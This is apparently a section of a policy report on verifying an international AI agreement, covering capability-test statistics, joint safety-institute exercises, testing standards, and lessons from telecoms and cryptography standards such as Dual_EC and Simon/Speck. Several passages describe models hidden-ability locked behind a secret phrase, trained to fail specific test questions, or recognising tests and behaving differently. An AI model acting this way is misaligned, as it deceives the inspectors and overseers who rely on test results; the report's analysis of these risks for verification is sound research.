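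The right number of attempts depends on the danger. A hacker can often see at once whether an attack has worked, and can let a model try hundreds of times. Someone following a model's instructions for growing a pathogen may need weeks in a laboratory to discover that the instructions are wrong. Counting the best of 20 answers is realistic for hacking, but it could exaggerate how much a model helps someone grow a pathogen. Governments would therefore have to choose the number of attempts along with the 20 per cent limit.

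Rare successes are also easy to miss. A laboratory that makes 20 attempts at a task with a 5 per cent success rate has a 36 per cent chance of seeing no successes. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a success rate is below 1 per cent, it would need about 300 attempts without a success.

Two laboratories can follow the same protocol perfectly and still get different scores. If a model has an even chance of solving each of 200 tasks, and each laboratory lets it try every task once, their scores will differ by more than 10 percentage points about one time in 20. Setting the model's randomness to zero does not fully remove this variation, because the way a computer groups requests can change the answers. As with compute, the parties would need a guard band around the limit, which they could narrow by running more attempts.

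### What the joint exercises tested

The network, then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, began testing models jointly in November 2024. In its pilot, led by the American, British and Singaporean institutes, members tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge and several languages, and checked whether it tended to invent facts missing from a text it was given. They used two platforms, Moonshot from Singapore and Inspect from Britain, and documented their procedures so they could discuss how differences in method affected the results. The published findings concern the procedures more than the model's scores.

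A second exercise examined whether AI models' safeguards work in different languages. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) presented it in Paris in February 2025. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea took part, according to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The institutes tested two models with public weights in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass safeguards. The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and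 the type of harm, as did the reliability of the AI model that marked the answers, compared with human reviewers. A model could therefore pass a protocol that specifies only English prompts and still give dangerous help in Telugu.

In July 2025 the same nine members tested agents, AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools. The tests covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) notes that three members, including the EU's AI Office, ran the cybersecurity tests. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) says the aim was to work towards common practices for testing agents.

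None of these exercises was a proficiency test of the kind the OPCW runs, so they provide little evidence of how much independent laboratories would disagree. In the pilot, members debugged their code together and discussed the preliminary results. This is a good way to write a shared method, but it can't show whether laboratories following the method independently would get the same results. A better trial for treaty purposes would send several institutes the same model and protocol and forbid them to communicate until all had submitted their scores.

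The network's July guidance also leaves out much of what an AI agreement would most need, including building new tests, interpreting results, testing safeguards, and measuring how much a model improves a person's ability to do something dangerous. It refers readers elsewhere for most questions about agents. After meeting in Seoul that month, members planned further guidance with particular attention to agents, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

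### Testing documents at NIST and SC 42

Much of the network's guidance builds on a NIST draft, NIST AI 800-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft until the end of March 2026. The network still cited the draft in July, and NIST does not appear to have published a final version since.

A companion document, NIST AI 800-3, describes how to measure uncertainty using statistical models that can estimate both the difficulty of each question and the ability of each AI model. NIST applied them to results from 22 AI models on three common tests and found that in many cases they measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. Laboratories in any country could use these methods without sharing test questions.

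The most recent draft, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), gives organisations a four-stage method for designing assessments to suit their own needs. That flexibility would help a hospital choosing software, but it makes the framework less suitable for a treaty, because two governments comparing models need to run the same test.

The ISO and IEC subcommittee SC 42 is writing a series on testing AI, numbered 42119. Its parts are technical specifications, which ISO and IEC publish when a subject is still developing or members cannot yet agree on a full standard. The part published in November 2025 (ISO, 2025) applies an existing series on software testing to AI and helps testers choose techniques according to the risks. ISO (2026) has since issued a second draft of a part on analysing whether systems meet their requirements.

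| Document | Subject | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 | Automated tests of language models | Draft of January 2026, comments closed in March |
| NIST AI 800-3 | Statistics for test results | Published February 2026 |
| NIST AI 200-2 | Assessments designed for an organisation's own needs | Draft of August 2026, comments closed in October |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | Software-testing methods applied to AI | Published November 2025 |
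| ISO/IEC TS 42119-3 | Verification and validation analysis | Second draft, 2026 |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-7 | Red teaming | Project registered April 2025, still at that stage in March 2026 |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 | Quality and safety of systems that generate text | Working draft, June 2026 |

Part 8, which Singapore proposed, is closest to what an agreement would need. ISO says its scope includes red teaming, the interpretation of results and documentation. It relies on the red-teaming part, for which ISO plans guidance on definitions, kinds of attack and how to run an assessment. China and the United States both take part in SC 42, so both will have scrutinized these texts, which is not true of the network's guidance. But the published scopes concern general quality and safety, and a treaty would still have to specify the number of attempts, the elicitation budget and the tests themselves.

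### Proving that the tested model is the one in use

In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model, with extra tuning for conversation, in a public ranking based on users' votes. It came second. The version Meta had released to the public was later ranked 32nd. Outsiders noticed the difference because they could download the public version and compare the two. A foreign inspector testing a closed model over the internet could not make that comparison, and the developer could redirect the inspector's questions to a weaker model.

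If the testers have the model's weights, the fingerprints described earlier solve part of this problem. A procedure might run as follows:

1. Before the test, the developer deposits a fingerprint of the weights and of everything else that affects the answers, such as the number format, hidden instructions, tools and safeguards.
2. The testers compute the fingerprint again from the copy they receive, in a facility that both sides have inspected.
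3. While the model is in use, inspectors compare the fingerprint of the copy on the servers, or repeat a random sample of its recorded answers with the tested copy.
4. If anything has changed, a rule agreed in advance determines how much of the test the laboratories repeat.

The last step matters because developers often change their models for legitimate reasons, such as compressing the weights to save money. A fingerprint shows that a model has changed but not by how much, so it cannot distinguish a trivial correction from a completely different model. Without a rule for small changes, the laboratories might never finish retesting.

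Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that many of the ideal technical solutions for verification are not yet feasible, but argue that more access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often substitute for them. In this case, inspectors could watch staff load the tested file onto the servers and seal the equipment, without waiting for a chip that both sides trust. Such access works only for declared data centres.

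A matching fingerprint also doesn't reveal whether a developer has trained the model to hide an ability. Such a model might fail every question about weapons unless the prompt contains a secret phrase. The tested and deployed copies would be identical, but only the developer could use the hidden ability. In experiments published in 2024, a little further training often restored an ability that researchers had deliberately locked this way. Testers would therefore need permission to train their copy further, which they may not have if they can only access it over the internet.

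### Public procedures and secret questions

A laboratory can publish its procedures without spoiling the test, but publishing the questions can spoil it. Developers may train on the questions, deliberately or because they appear in internet data, and the model then scores higher than it would on new ones. A party that wants a low score could train its model to fail those specific questions. Publishing questions about weapons can also do harm directly, because a good set shows which steps are difficult and the marking scheme contains the answers.

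According to UK AISI, Canada's AI safety institute has proposed combining as much openness as possible about a test's purpose and method with "selective disclosure". Evaluators would withhold test data on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, as well as details of successful ways around safeguards.

A standards body could publish the open part of such a scheme for use between rivals. This part would contain the file formats, the statistics, the rules on attempts and elicitation, the chain of custody and the form of the report. It could also include harmless practice tasks and the scores of a model with public weights on those tasks. Before handling anything secret, a new laboratory would have to reproduce these scores to show that its equipment and software work.

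A closed group of specialists appointed by the treaty parties would write and keep the dangerous test questions. Each side could contribute half the questions and deposit cryptographic hashes of them before the test, so that neither could change its questions afterwards without detection. Questions would be drawn at random inside the secure facility, and only the scores would leave it. A model that lacks the ability being tested could serve as a negative control. If it scored well, the questions would be too easy to show whether other models have the ability.

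The group would have to keep writing new questions, because the developer being inspected may see some of them during each test. If the group has 1,000 questions and draws 100 at random each time, the developer could have seen about 65 per cent of them after ten tests. New questions might be harder or easier than the old ones, so a score of 20 per cent could reflect different abilities on different tests. School exam boards face the same problem and often repeat a few old questions in each new paper to compare its difficulty with that of earlier papers.

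Some working arrangements already come close to this. In July, NIST (2026) described a new programme that tests volunteers' models on unseen data in a closed environment, with common measures and scoring. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced joint research with a non-profit that makes software for computing on data without its owner handing it over. The research aims to make testing possible even when the model, the data or the questions must stay confidential. Both projects require all participants to accept NIST as the host, which China would be unlikely to do.

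Software cannot remove every reason for secrecy, because a government's test questions reveal something about what its weapons scientists know and which routes to a weapon worry them. The United States and China would probably find it easier to share questions about hacking, or about pathogens already described in the scientific literature, than questions about nuclear weapon design.

### How much weight current tests can bear

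METR, an American non-profit that evaluates advanced models, has produced some of the best evidence on the state of the science. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to find an upper bound on the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that had defeated every public model METR had previously evaluated, and METR could not set the bound without harder tasks. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based that judgment partly on other evidence, including information from Anthropic. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had also warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

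More access does not necessarily settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic shared extensive non-public data with METR for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If a friendly evaluator with this much information cannot be certain which side of a threshold a model falls on, hostile governments would have plenty of room to disagree.

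Tests of a model's intentions are weaker still. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims nobody had given them, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models were not capable enough. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods behind the assessment would detect a higher risk. Their review was relatively brief and used only Anthropic's internal report as evidence. Anthropic removed nothing from the review but could have vetoed its publication, a power that a treaty laboratory could hardly give to the party being inspected.

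One reason for the doubt is that models can recognise a test. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. An AI model might behave differently in a test even if nobody programmed it to, and METR (2026) warned in March that this could weaken the results of Anthropic's alignment tests. The network asks evaluators to report any sign in a model's output that it recognised the test, but acknowledges that a model may do so without mentioning it.

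Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are talking about verifying and auditing safety before the science can support it. She points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies do not make standardised claims about risk that outsiders could cleanly check. This is a strong argument against a standard that certifies models as safe, but a weaker one against shared tests of particular abilities, which could show two governments whether their models were approaching the same danger.

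Success in such a test is also better evidence than failure. If a model breaks into a secure test network and testers can rule out cheating from the logs, the model has the ability. A failure may mean only that the testers used a poor prompt or that the model held back. An agreement could therefore impose duties after a high score, such as stronger security or a halt to deployment, without treating a low score as permission to go ahead. Developers would then have a reason to avoid finding dangerous abilities, so the testers would have to be independent of the developers.

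## Telecoms and cryptography standards written by rivals

Engineers from rival countries would have to spend years drafting verification methods for an AI agreement together, and their governments would then have to trust those methods. Chinese and Western companies have done this with mobile phone standards while their governments were in open dispute. In other cases, one country's laws made it risky for its engineers to work with the other's, or a committee refused a method because members distrusted its designers.

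### Why Chinese and Western companies wrote 5G together

The 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), founded in 1998, writes the specifications for mobile networks. Seven telecoms standards organisations from China, Europe, India, Japan, South Korea and the United States run it. Companies such as Huawei, Ericsson and Qualcomm join through one of the seven and send engineers to its working groups. The groups normally decide by consensus, but a chair can call a vote, in which a proposal needs 71 per cent to pass. Each of the seven organisations then publishes the finished text as its own standard, so China and the United States both adopt it through a domestic body.

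The companies compete hard inside this process. In 2016 they disagreed over how 5G phones should correct errors in radio signals. Huawei favoured a method called polar codes, while Qualcomm and others preferred LDPC. Over two meetings that autumn, the working group chose LDPC for users' data and polar codes for the control signals that manage the connection. Two years later, Chinese internet users accused the computer maker Lenovo of disloyalty for having supported LDPC, and its founder had to defend the company publicly. By then 3GPP had almost finished the first complete set of 5G specifications, which it approved in June 2018.

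The companies stay in 3GPP because leaving would cost them money. Third-generation networks used several incompatible technologies, including a Chinese one, TD-SCDMA, which China Mobile had to use although few foreign phones supported it. Since the fourth generation, a manufacturer has been able to sell much the same phone almost everywhere. Companies also earn royalties on patented inventions that a phone must use to meet the standard. Qualcomm makes more than $5 billion a year from licensing, and in 2021 Huawei announced that it would charge up to $2.50 for each 5G phone. A company that left 3GPP would keep its existing patents but lose its chance to get new inventions into the next generation of the standard.

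A verification method would offer few such rewards. A power meter that satisfies foreign inspectors does not make a data centre more attractive to customers, and Cihon had noted that markets do little to spread standards of this kind. Patents could even cause trouble. If an American company owned the patent on a compulsory device, the agreement would make Chinese data centres pay it royalties. The parties could insist on free licences, but they would then probably have to pay for the engineers' time themselves.

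Attestation is a partial exception, since banks and cloud companies already want it. Governments could also create a reward by linking verification to trade. For example, the United States might allow exports of advanced chips to data centres that install the agreed meters. Chinese companies would then have a commercial reason to help write a good standard for the meters, but only as long as they expected the export policy to last.

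### How export law reached the meeting room

On 16 May 2019 the US Department of Commerce added Huawei and 68 of its affiliates to its Entity List. Anyone sending them goods, software or technical information covered by American export law needs a licence. An email or conversation can count as an export, as IEEE (2019) warned its members, so an engineer who explained an unpublished design to a Huawei colleague could be breaking the law.

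IEEE, which is incorporated in New York State, first responded by barring Huawei employees from editing and peer-reviewing papers for its journals. The China Computer Federation said it would suspend cooperation with IEEE's publications division, according to siliconindia's *Science publisher IEEE lifts ban on Huawei reviewers*. The restrictions lasted less than two weeks. The South China Morning Post reported that IEEE lifted them on 2 June, after the US government clarified that export controls did not apply to IEEE's publishing.

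The restrictions on Huawei had never applied to IEEE's standards meetings because those were open to any interested participant, according to the IEEE Standards Association's *Statement on Participation of BIS Entity List Entity or Individual*. Openness also made it lawful for Huawei employees to take part in IEEE's journals and conferences. Under the revised guidance, they could join a technical mailing list only if the list or its archive was public, and IEEE advised members to ask a lawyer about private discussions. Engineers working on AI verification would need some private discussions, for example about ways to defeat a meter's seal.

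The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) spent the next five years trying to let American companies resume standards work with listed firms.

| Date | Step | Standards work it allowed |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Temporary licence | Work with Huawei on 5G in recognised standards bodies |
| June 2020 | First rule | Release of low-level technology and software to Huawei in "standards organizations" |
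| September 2022 | Second rule | Similar releases to many other listed organisations, plus some cryptographic technology |
| July 2024 | Third rule | Qualifying standards work no longer falls under the export regulations at all |

The motive was to protect American influence. In 2020 the U.S. Department of Commerce said it wanted American technologies to become international standards. Edison Lee, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, told the South China Morning Post that Washington had simply recognised that it was too late and too expensive for any country to develop its own 5G standard.

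The first rule left companies uncertain, partly because it covered only Huawei while other listed firms attended the same meetings. According to BIS (2024), American companies stopped sharing information in international standards bodies, and those bodies came to see the United States as a poor place to meet. One organisation that commented on the second rule expected its lawyers to forbid it from attending any meeting where a listed party might be present. BIS concluded that losing influence over standards was a greater threat to national security than releasing low-level technology.

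Formal standards bodies were better protected than industry groups. The O-RAN Alliance is a group of phone companies and suppliers that writes specifications for radio networks. Its five founding members had a veto, so it did not clearly qualify as a "standards organization" under the first rule, according to Light Reading. In 2021 Nokia suspended its technical work there because some Chinese members were on the Entity List, and returned after the alliance changed its procedures. A small consortium drafting AI verification methods could face the same interruption.

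The 2024 exemption was still in force in June 2025 under BIS's *Patents and standards-related activity*, and BIS does not appear to have withdrawn it since. The first of its two conditions that matter for an AI agreement is that participants must be working on a published standard or intend to publish the result. The exemption would not cover a group writing secret test questions, so the US government would have to authorise that work separately.

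Second, the information must be low-level or concern certain cryptographic functions. A committee could therefore discuss how a chip signs its evidence, but an American engineer would probably still need a licence to show a listed Chinese company the protected circuits of an advanced AI chip. The 2024 rule removed a clause that limited the exemption to standards "with which compliance is not mandatory", which could have excluded a standard written for a treaty.

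### When a regulator stops accepting foreign laboratories

American policy on testing has moved in the opposite direction. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must approve most phones, computers and other devices that emit radio signals before companies can sell them in the United States, and it relies on recognised laboratories to test them. In May 2025 it adopted rules to exclude laboratories owned, directed or controlled by "untrustworthy actors" that threaten national security (FCC (2025)). In September the FCC began proceedings against seven laboratories owned or controlled by the Chinese government. By the end of April 2026 it had removed or refused 23 laboratories, according to FCC (2026).

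On 29 October 2026 the FCC went further and voted to bar all laboratories in countries, including China, that do not give American laboratories reciprocal treatment. The ban will take effect in December 2028 (The Express Tribune, *FCC votes to ban all Chinese labs from testing US electronics*, 2026). The vote was unanimous, although Chinese laboratories had tested more than 82 per cent of the new devices approved in 2025 (Neenan, *FCC Votes to Block Chinese Labs from Testing U.S. Equipment*, 2026).

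All these laboratories had to meet ISO/IEC 17025, the same general standard that the OPCW requires. The FCC objected to them mostly on grounds other than technical competence. Its chairman, Brendan Carr, said that laboratories see confidential details of products months before they go on sale, and could steal designs or let insecure equipment through. The FCC's *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies, Measurement Facilities* (2026) adds that American laboratories must answer the regulator's questions under American law, while some foreign companies have used the rules on serving legal documents abroad to avoid answering.

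The OPCW uses laboratories in rival states despite similar worries because duplicate analyses and hidden controls let it avoid trusting any one of them. The FCC, by contrast, normally accepts a report from one laboratory that the manufacturer chose. An AI agreement that copied the FCC's arrangement could lose its laboratories in a trade dispute. If the agreement instead paired a laboratory from each side and guaranteed recognition of both in its text, neither government could exclude the other's laboratory without openly breaking the agreement.

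### WAPI and New IP

Some proposals failed because one side brought a nearly finished design and asked the others to accept it. In 2003 China announced that wireless equipment sold there would have to use WAPI, its own security method for Wi-Fi. WAPI relied on a secret cipher, and foreign manufacturers could obtain it only through designated Chinese companies, some of which were their competitors. After American protests, China suspended the requirement indefinitely in April 2004.

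China then submitted WAPI to ISO and IEC. Approval would have made a Chinese requirement to use it much easier to defend under World Trade Organization rules, which favour international standards. The two bodies' joint committee was also considering IEEE's rival method, 802.11i. In March 2006 the national bodies approved 802.11i and rejected WAPI. China appealed, accusing IEEE's supporters of unfair conduct, and its delegation walked out of a meeting in Prague that June. China began a second attempt in 2009 but later withdrew the proposal.

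ISO and IEC did later accept the cipher inside WAPI. China published it in 2006, cryptographers around the world studied it, and in 2021 the two bodies added it to their standard for such ciphers under the name SM4. It is one of the Chinese methods that a Trusted Platform Module can use. Publication may not explain the different outcomes, because many other things changed between the two votes, but it at least allowed foreign experts to judge the cipher for themselves.

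New IP, a proposed redesign of the protocols that carry data across the internet, led to a dispute over which organisation should do the work. In September 2019 Huawei, Chinese state-owned network operators and China's industry ministry asked the ITU to study the design. They argued that existing protocols could not guarantee delivery times for uses such as remote surgery. Critics in Europe and the United States feared that the design would make it easier for governments to control who could connect.

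The IETF, which maintains the existing protocols, replied in March 2020 that engineers could extend them to meet these needs, and that a second set of protocols would create networks that didn't work together properly. The ITU never adopted New IP, though parts of it reappeared in proposals under other names. Its supporters had taken it to the ITU, where governments have the final say, and bypassed the IETF, where most internet engineers work. The parties to an AI agreement could avoid a similar dispute by choosing the standards body together before either submits a draft.

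These failures also suggest that a determined government cannot easily get a text adopted. The United States Studies Centre in Sydney found that China had become the most active participant in ISO and IEC, but did not yet appear to have captured either organisation.

### A random number generator with a possible secret key

A committee that knows who is proposing a standard may still not know what the designer knows about it. The best-known example is Dual_EC, a procedure for generating the unpredictable numbers that encryption needs. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones, promoted it. ISO and IEC included it in a standard in 2005, and NIST did so in 2006.

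Dual_EC uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Multiplying such a point by a number is easy, but working backwards from the result to the number is practically impossible. The computer holds a secret number *s*. It calculates *s* × Q and releases most of the digits of the result as its random output, then calculates *s* × P to get its next secret number. Suppose whoever chose the points knows a number *e* for which P = *e* × Q. Then:

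*e* × (*s* × Q) = *s* × (*e* × Q) = *s* × P

Anyone who knows *e* can therefore turn one output into the next secret number and predict every later output. The computer leaves out 16 bits of each output, but that means only 65,536 possibilities to try.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed this out in August 2007. They could not show that anyone knew *e*, and Dual_EC stayed in the standards. In September 2013 the New York Times reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, in which the agency described becoming the sole editor of the international standard. NIST then advised against using Dual_EC and later removed it.

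Someone else had meanwhile exploited the same weakness. In 2015 Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, disclosed that intruders had altered its software. Researchers found that the equipment used Dual_EC and that the intruders had replaced Q with a different point, for which they presumably knew the matching number.

### Why ISO and IEC refused Simon and Speck

In October 2014, a year after the Snowden reports, the NSA proposed two ciphers, Simon and Speck, for an ISO/IEC standard on encryption for small devices such as sensors. Both were efficient, and outside cryptographers had broken only weakened versions. In the first consultation, Russia joined the United States in supporting them, while Germany and Norway objected. By 2016 the proposal was causing heated debate, according to *ISO/IEC SC 27, NSA, Shrimp and Crab* (2016), a participant's account from Newcastle University.

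Much of the debate over Simon and Speck concerned the NSA's reasons for its design choices. These ciphers scramble data in repeated steps called rounds, and designers add a safety margin of extra rounds beyond what the best known attack can break. The NSA had not explained how it chose the number of rounds. In 2017 it released a document that relied largely on other people's analyses and put the safety margin at more than 25 per cent of the rounds. Using the document's own figures, critics calculated margins as low as 12.5 per cent for some versions of Simon and at most 18.2 per cent for Speck.

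At a meeting in Berlin that October, experts asked whether the NSA had known in 2013 about all the attacks that outsiders later published, and whether it knew of any others. Its representatives refused to answer. Two of the ciphers' designers were also the project's editors, so they were responsible for resolving objections to their own work. The table shows the formal ballots. Approval required about two-thirds of the votes cast, excluding abstentions.

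| Ballot closed | In favour | Against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2017 | 15 | 8 | 65% |
| Later in 2017 | 15 | 7 | 68% |
| February 2018 | 14 | 8 | 64% |

The second ballot just reached the threshold, but objections continued and the committee held a third. At a meeting in Wuhan in April 2018, eight countries voted to cancel the project, four voted to continue it and four abstained. The working group stated that there was not enough confidence in the ciphers, and that the decision was not a judgement on their security. *ISO Rejects NSA Encryption Algorithms* (Schneier, 2017) quotes a Reuters report that traced the distrust largely to the Snowden documents, which included a budget request to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems".

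Later in 2018, a different ISO/IEC subcommittee, responsible for radio tags, published standards that use both ciphers. An AI agreement would therefore have to name the exact documents it accepts, because approval by one part of ISO or IEC does not show that the experts most concerned about security were satisfied.

### Why a hidden weakness matters more in verification

Some risk of hidden weaknesses is tolerable in commerce, because a company that sells encryption usually wants it to work and a customer who finds a fault can change supplier. But in verification, the inspected party may have helped to write the method and could gain a great deal by defeating it. The verifier may never notice, because successful deception looks the same as compliance.

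Predictable random numbers would defeat the network taps described earlier, which rely on random checks of the recorded fingerprints. If the owner could predict which fingerprints the verifier would check, it could falsify all the others (99.9 per cent of the total in the earlier example) and still pass every check.

A government caught cheating could falsely claim that its rival had built a secret flaw into the verification method and used it to forge the evidence. If the method's designers had kept the reasons for their design choices secret, as the NSA did, other governments would find it hard to dismiss the claim.

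### Safeguards that cryptographers adopted

Cryptographers' best-known way to deal with distrust is an open competition. In 1997 NIST invited proposals for a new encryption standard, then published the 15 candidates it accepted and encouraged everyone to attack them. It chose Rijndael, designed by two Belgians, and the US government later approved it for classified information. Flaws can still go unnoticed for years in such a competition. In 2022 two researchers broke SIKE in about an hour on a single processor core, after it had survived nearly five years in NIST's contest for encryption that resists quantum computers. Governments could run a similar contest for power meters and network taps, with prizes for teams that defeat them.

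Designers also publish reasons for their choices. Many take the fixed numbers in a cipher from the digits of pi or another familiar source, so that nobody can suspect them of picking values with a secret property. When IBM and the NSA withheld the reasons for part of DES, the American encryption standard of 1977, many people suspected a hidden weakness, but the designers had in fact strengthened DES against a powerful form of attack that outsiders did not publish until around 1990. In compute accounting, the number of operations per joule is the figure that most needs a published derivation, because a small change in it could hide a large amount of computing.

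Another safeguard is to have two teams implement a specification separately, so that any difference between their results exposes an ambiguity or an error. The IETF requires at least two independent implementations before a specification can become a full Internet Standard. Under an AI agreement, each side could build its own recorder, and both would have to produce the same fingerprints. Comparing implementations would not reveal a flaw in the specified design, since every correct implementation of Dual_EC had the same weakness.

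The two sides can also share the choice of random numbers:

1. Each side picks a secret random number and gives the other its digital fingerprint.
2. Both reveal their numbers and check them against the fingerprints.
3. A computer combines the two numbers, and the result decides which records the verifier checks.

Neither side can predict the result if the other chose its number at random. A side could still refuse to reveal its number after seeing the other's, so the agreement would have to treat refusal as a failed inspection.

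Dual_EC also shows that a known flaw can stay in a standard for years. Shumow and Ferguson described the problem publicly about a year after NIST published its standard, but NIST took six more years to act, partly because nobody could prove that the NSA had the secret number. An AI agreement could require the parties to replace a component once experts from either side showed that such a secret could exist, without first establishing who was to blame.

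### What rivals can develop together

Governments may also hesitate to cooperate on verification because they fear helping a rival's AI industry. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) examines this concern for four kinds of work: verification mechanisms, protocols, infrastructure and evaluations. Verification mechanisms are technical ways to check claims about AI systems or the computers they run on. Protocols are written procedures and best practices, including standards. Infrastructure means shared computers and software, and evaluations are tests of models. The table summarises the paper's assessment of four risks.

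| Risk | Verification mechanisms | Protocols | Infrastructure | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making AI more capable everywhere | Unlikely for most, such as measuring training compute | Low if they record existing knowledge | Possible, since the tools have many uses | Mostly indirect, as developers compete for high scores |
| Helping a rival catch up | Low if the claims concern facts both sides know | Minimal if both sides already have the knowledge | Limited, since all parties have access | Higher for ways of drawing out a model's full abilities |
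| Revealing other secrets | Details of chips and data-centre security | Little, if they avoid sensitive subjects | Sometimes details of national systems | High for tests of hacking, low for tests of bias |
| Giving a rival a chance to do harm | Hidden flaws that let it fake compliance | No direct access to AI systems, but it may steer the text | Misuse of shared computers, or tampering | Tampering with test systems or models |

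Bucknall and colleagues judged that verification mechanisms and protocols are easier areas for cooperation. A verification method usually has to confirm only what the inspected party has already declared, so it need not reveal how to build a better model. Protocols mostly record what both sides already know. Tests are harder to share because the prompts that bring out a model's dangerous abilities can also help a developer improve the model.

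This is expert judgement about whole fields, and individual projects could turn out differently. Research on secure chips may require detailed knowledge of existing hardware, and inspectors may learn how a data centre protects itself. Bucknall and colleagues cite the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries photographed each other's territory from aircraft, as an example of limiting what a verifier learns. The treaty allowed only certified sensors with an agreed resolution and let the observed country inspect the aircraft before the flight. An agreement could similarly fix how often a power meter takes a reading, so that the readings are enough to estimate total computation but reveal less about how the developer trains its models.

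To catch hidden flaws, Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools in public and paying outsiders who find faults. Public development would also fit the American exemption for standards that participants intend to publish. But a public design does not show that a particular meter follows it, so the two sides would have to test real devices together. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar in 1988, when scientists from each country measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. The experiment helped them agree on verification rules for a treaty they had signed in 1974 but not yet brought into force.

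## What China seeks from technical standards

Governments' aims for standards affect whether engineers from rival countries can draft a verification method together. China's leaders have published their aims in unusual detail, with numerical targets. Their plans focus far more on industry and trade than on arms control, but parts cover computing power and AI model testing.

### How a recommended standard becomes compulsory

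The Standardization Administration of China (SAC) manages the country's national standards and represents it at ISO and IEC. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology leads for China at the ITU. About 2,000 of China's more than 40,000 national standards are mandatory, mostly for health, safety and national security, and the rest are recommended. Ministries also issue standards for their own industries. A 2017 revision of the Standardization Law allowed registered associations to write standards too, which lets companies respond faster to new technology.

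In AI, regulators often make voluntary texts binding in practice. A company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public must first carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In February 2024 the national committee for cybersecurity standards, TC260, published a document that lists 31 risks and explains how to do the assessment. The company compiles at least 2,000 test questions and puts at least 1,000 of them to the model, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of forbidden questions, but no more than 5 per cent of a sample of harmless ones. In April 2025 China turned the document into a recommended national standard, GB/T 45654.

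Rival countries could use little of this document directly. It sets both a test method and a pass threshold, which an international agreement would have to separate. Because each company writes its own questions, two models with the same score may have been given tests of very different difficulty. Several of the risks it covers concern political content, such as violations of "core socialist values", which a foreign laboratory would have no reason to test. The rules on sample sizes and on measuring wrongful refusals would be easier to share.

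The same few institutions handle domestic and international standards work. The China Electronics Standardization Institute, which belongs to the industry ministry, provides the secretariat of TC260. It also runs the national AI subcommittee and coordinates Chinese contributions to its international counterpart, SC 42. The ministry also set up its own AI committee in December 2024. Foreign companies have some access to this system. TC260 admitted Microsoft, Intel, Cisco and IBM to working groups in 2016.

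For each international committee, SAC names a Chinese institution to organise the country's input. Some local governments pay a company up to 1 million yuan (about $140,000) for leading the writing of an international standard.

### Targets for standards, and how far China has met them

The Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the National Standardization Development Outline in October 2021. Four government bodies, including SAC and the industry ministry, followed it in 2024 with a plan for AI standards. The table lists the main numerical targets in both documents.

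| Document | Target | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 outline | Convert at least 85 per cent of relevant international standards into Chinese ones | 2025 |
| 2021 outline | Develop a national standard in under 18 months on average | 2025 |
| 2021 outline | Obtain standards from at least half of state research projects on key shared technologies and applications | 2025 |
| 2024 AI plan | Write more than 50 new national and industry standards | 2026 |
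| 2024 AI plan | Take part in writing more than 20 international standards | 2026 |
| 2024 AI plan | Have more than 1,000 companies promote and apply the standards | 2026 |

The conversion rate is a loose measure, because a Chinese text can count as converted even if it changes parts of the international one. Progress on AI is easier to see. The chatbot requirements went from TC260 document to national standard in 14 months, within the outline's target for an average project. Two companion standards, on training data and its labelling, came out at the same time. A mandatory standard for marking AI-generated content took effect in September 2025. The final count for the AI plan is not due until the end of this year. Meeting the plan's target of fifty standards would show little about their quality, because standards count towards it even if nobody uses them.

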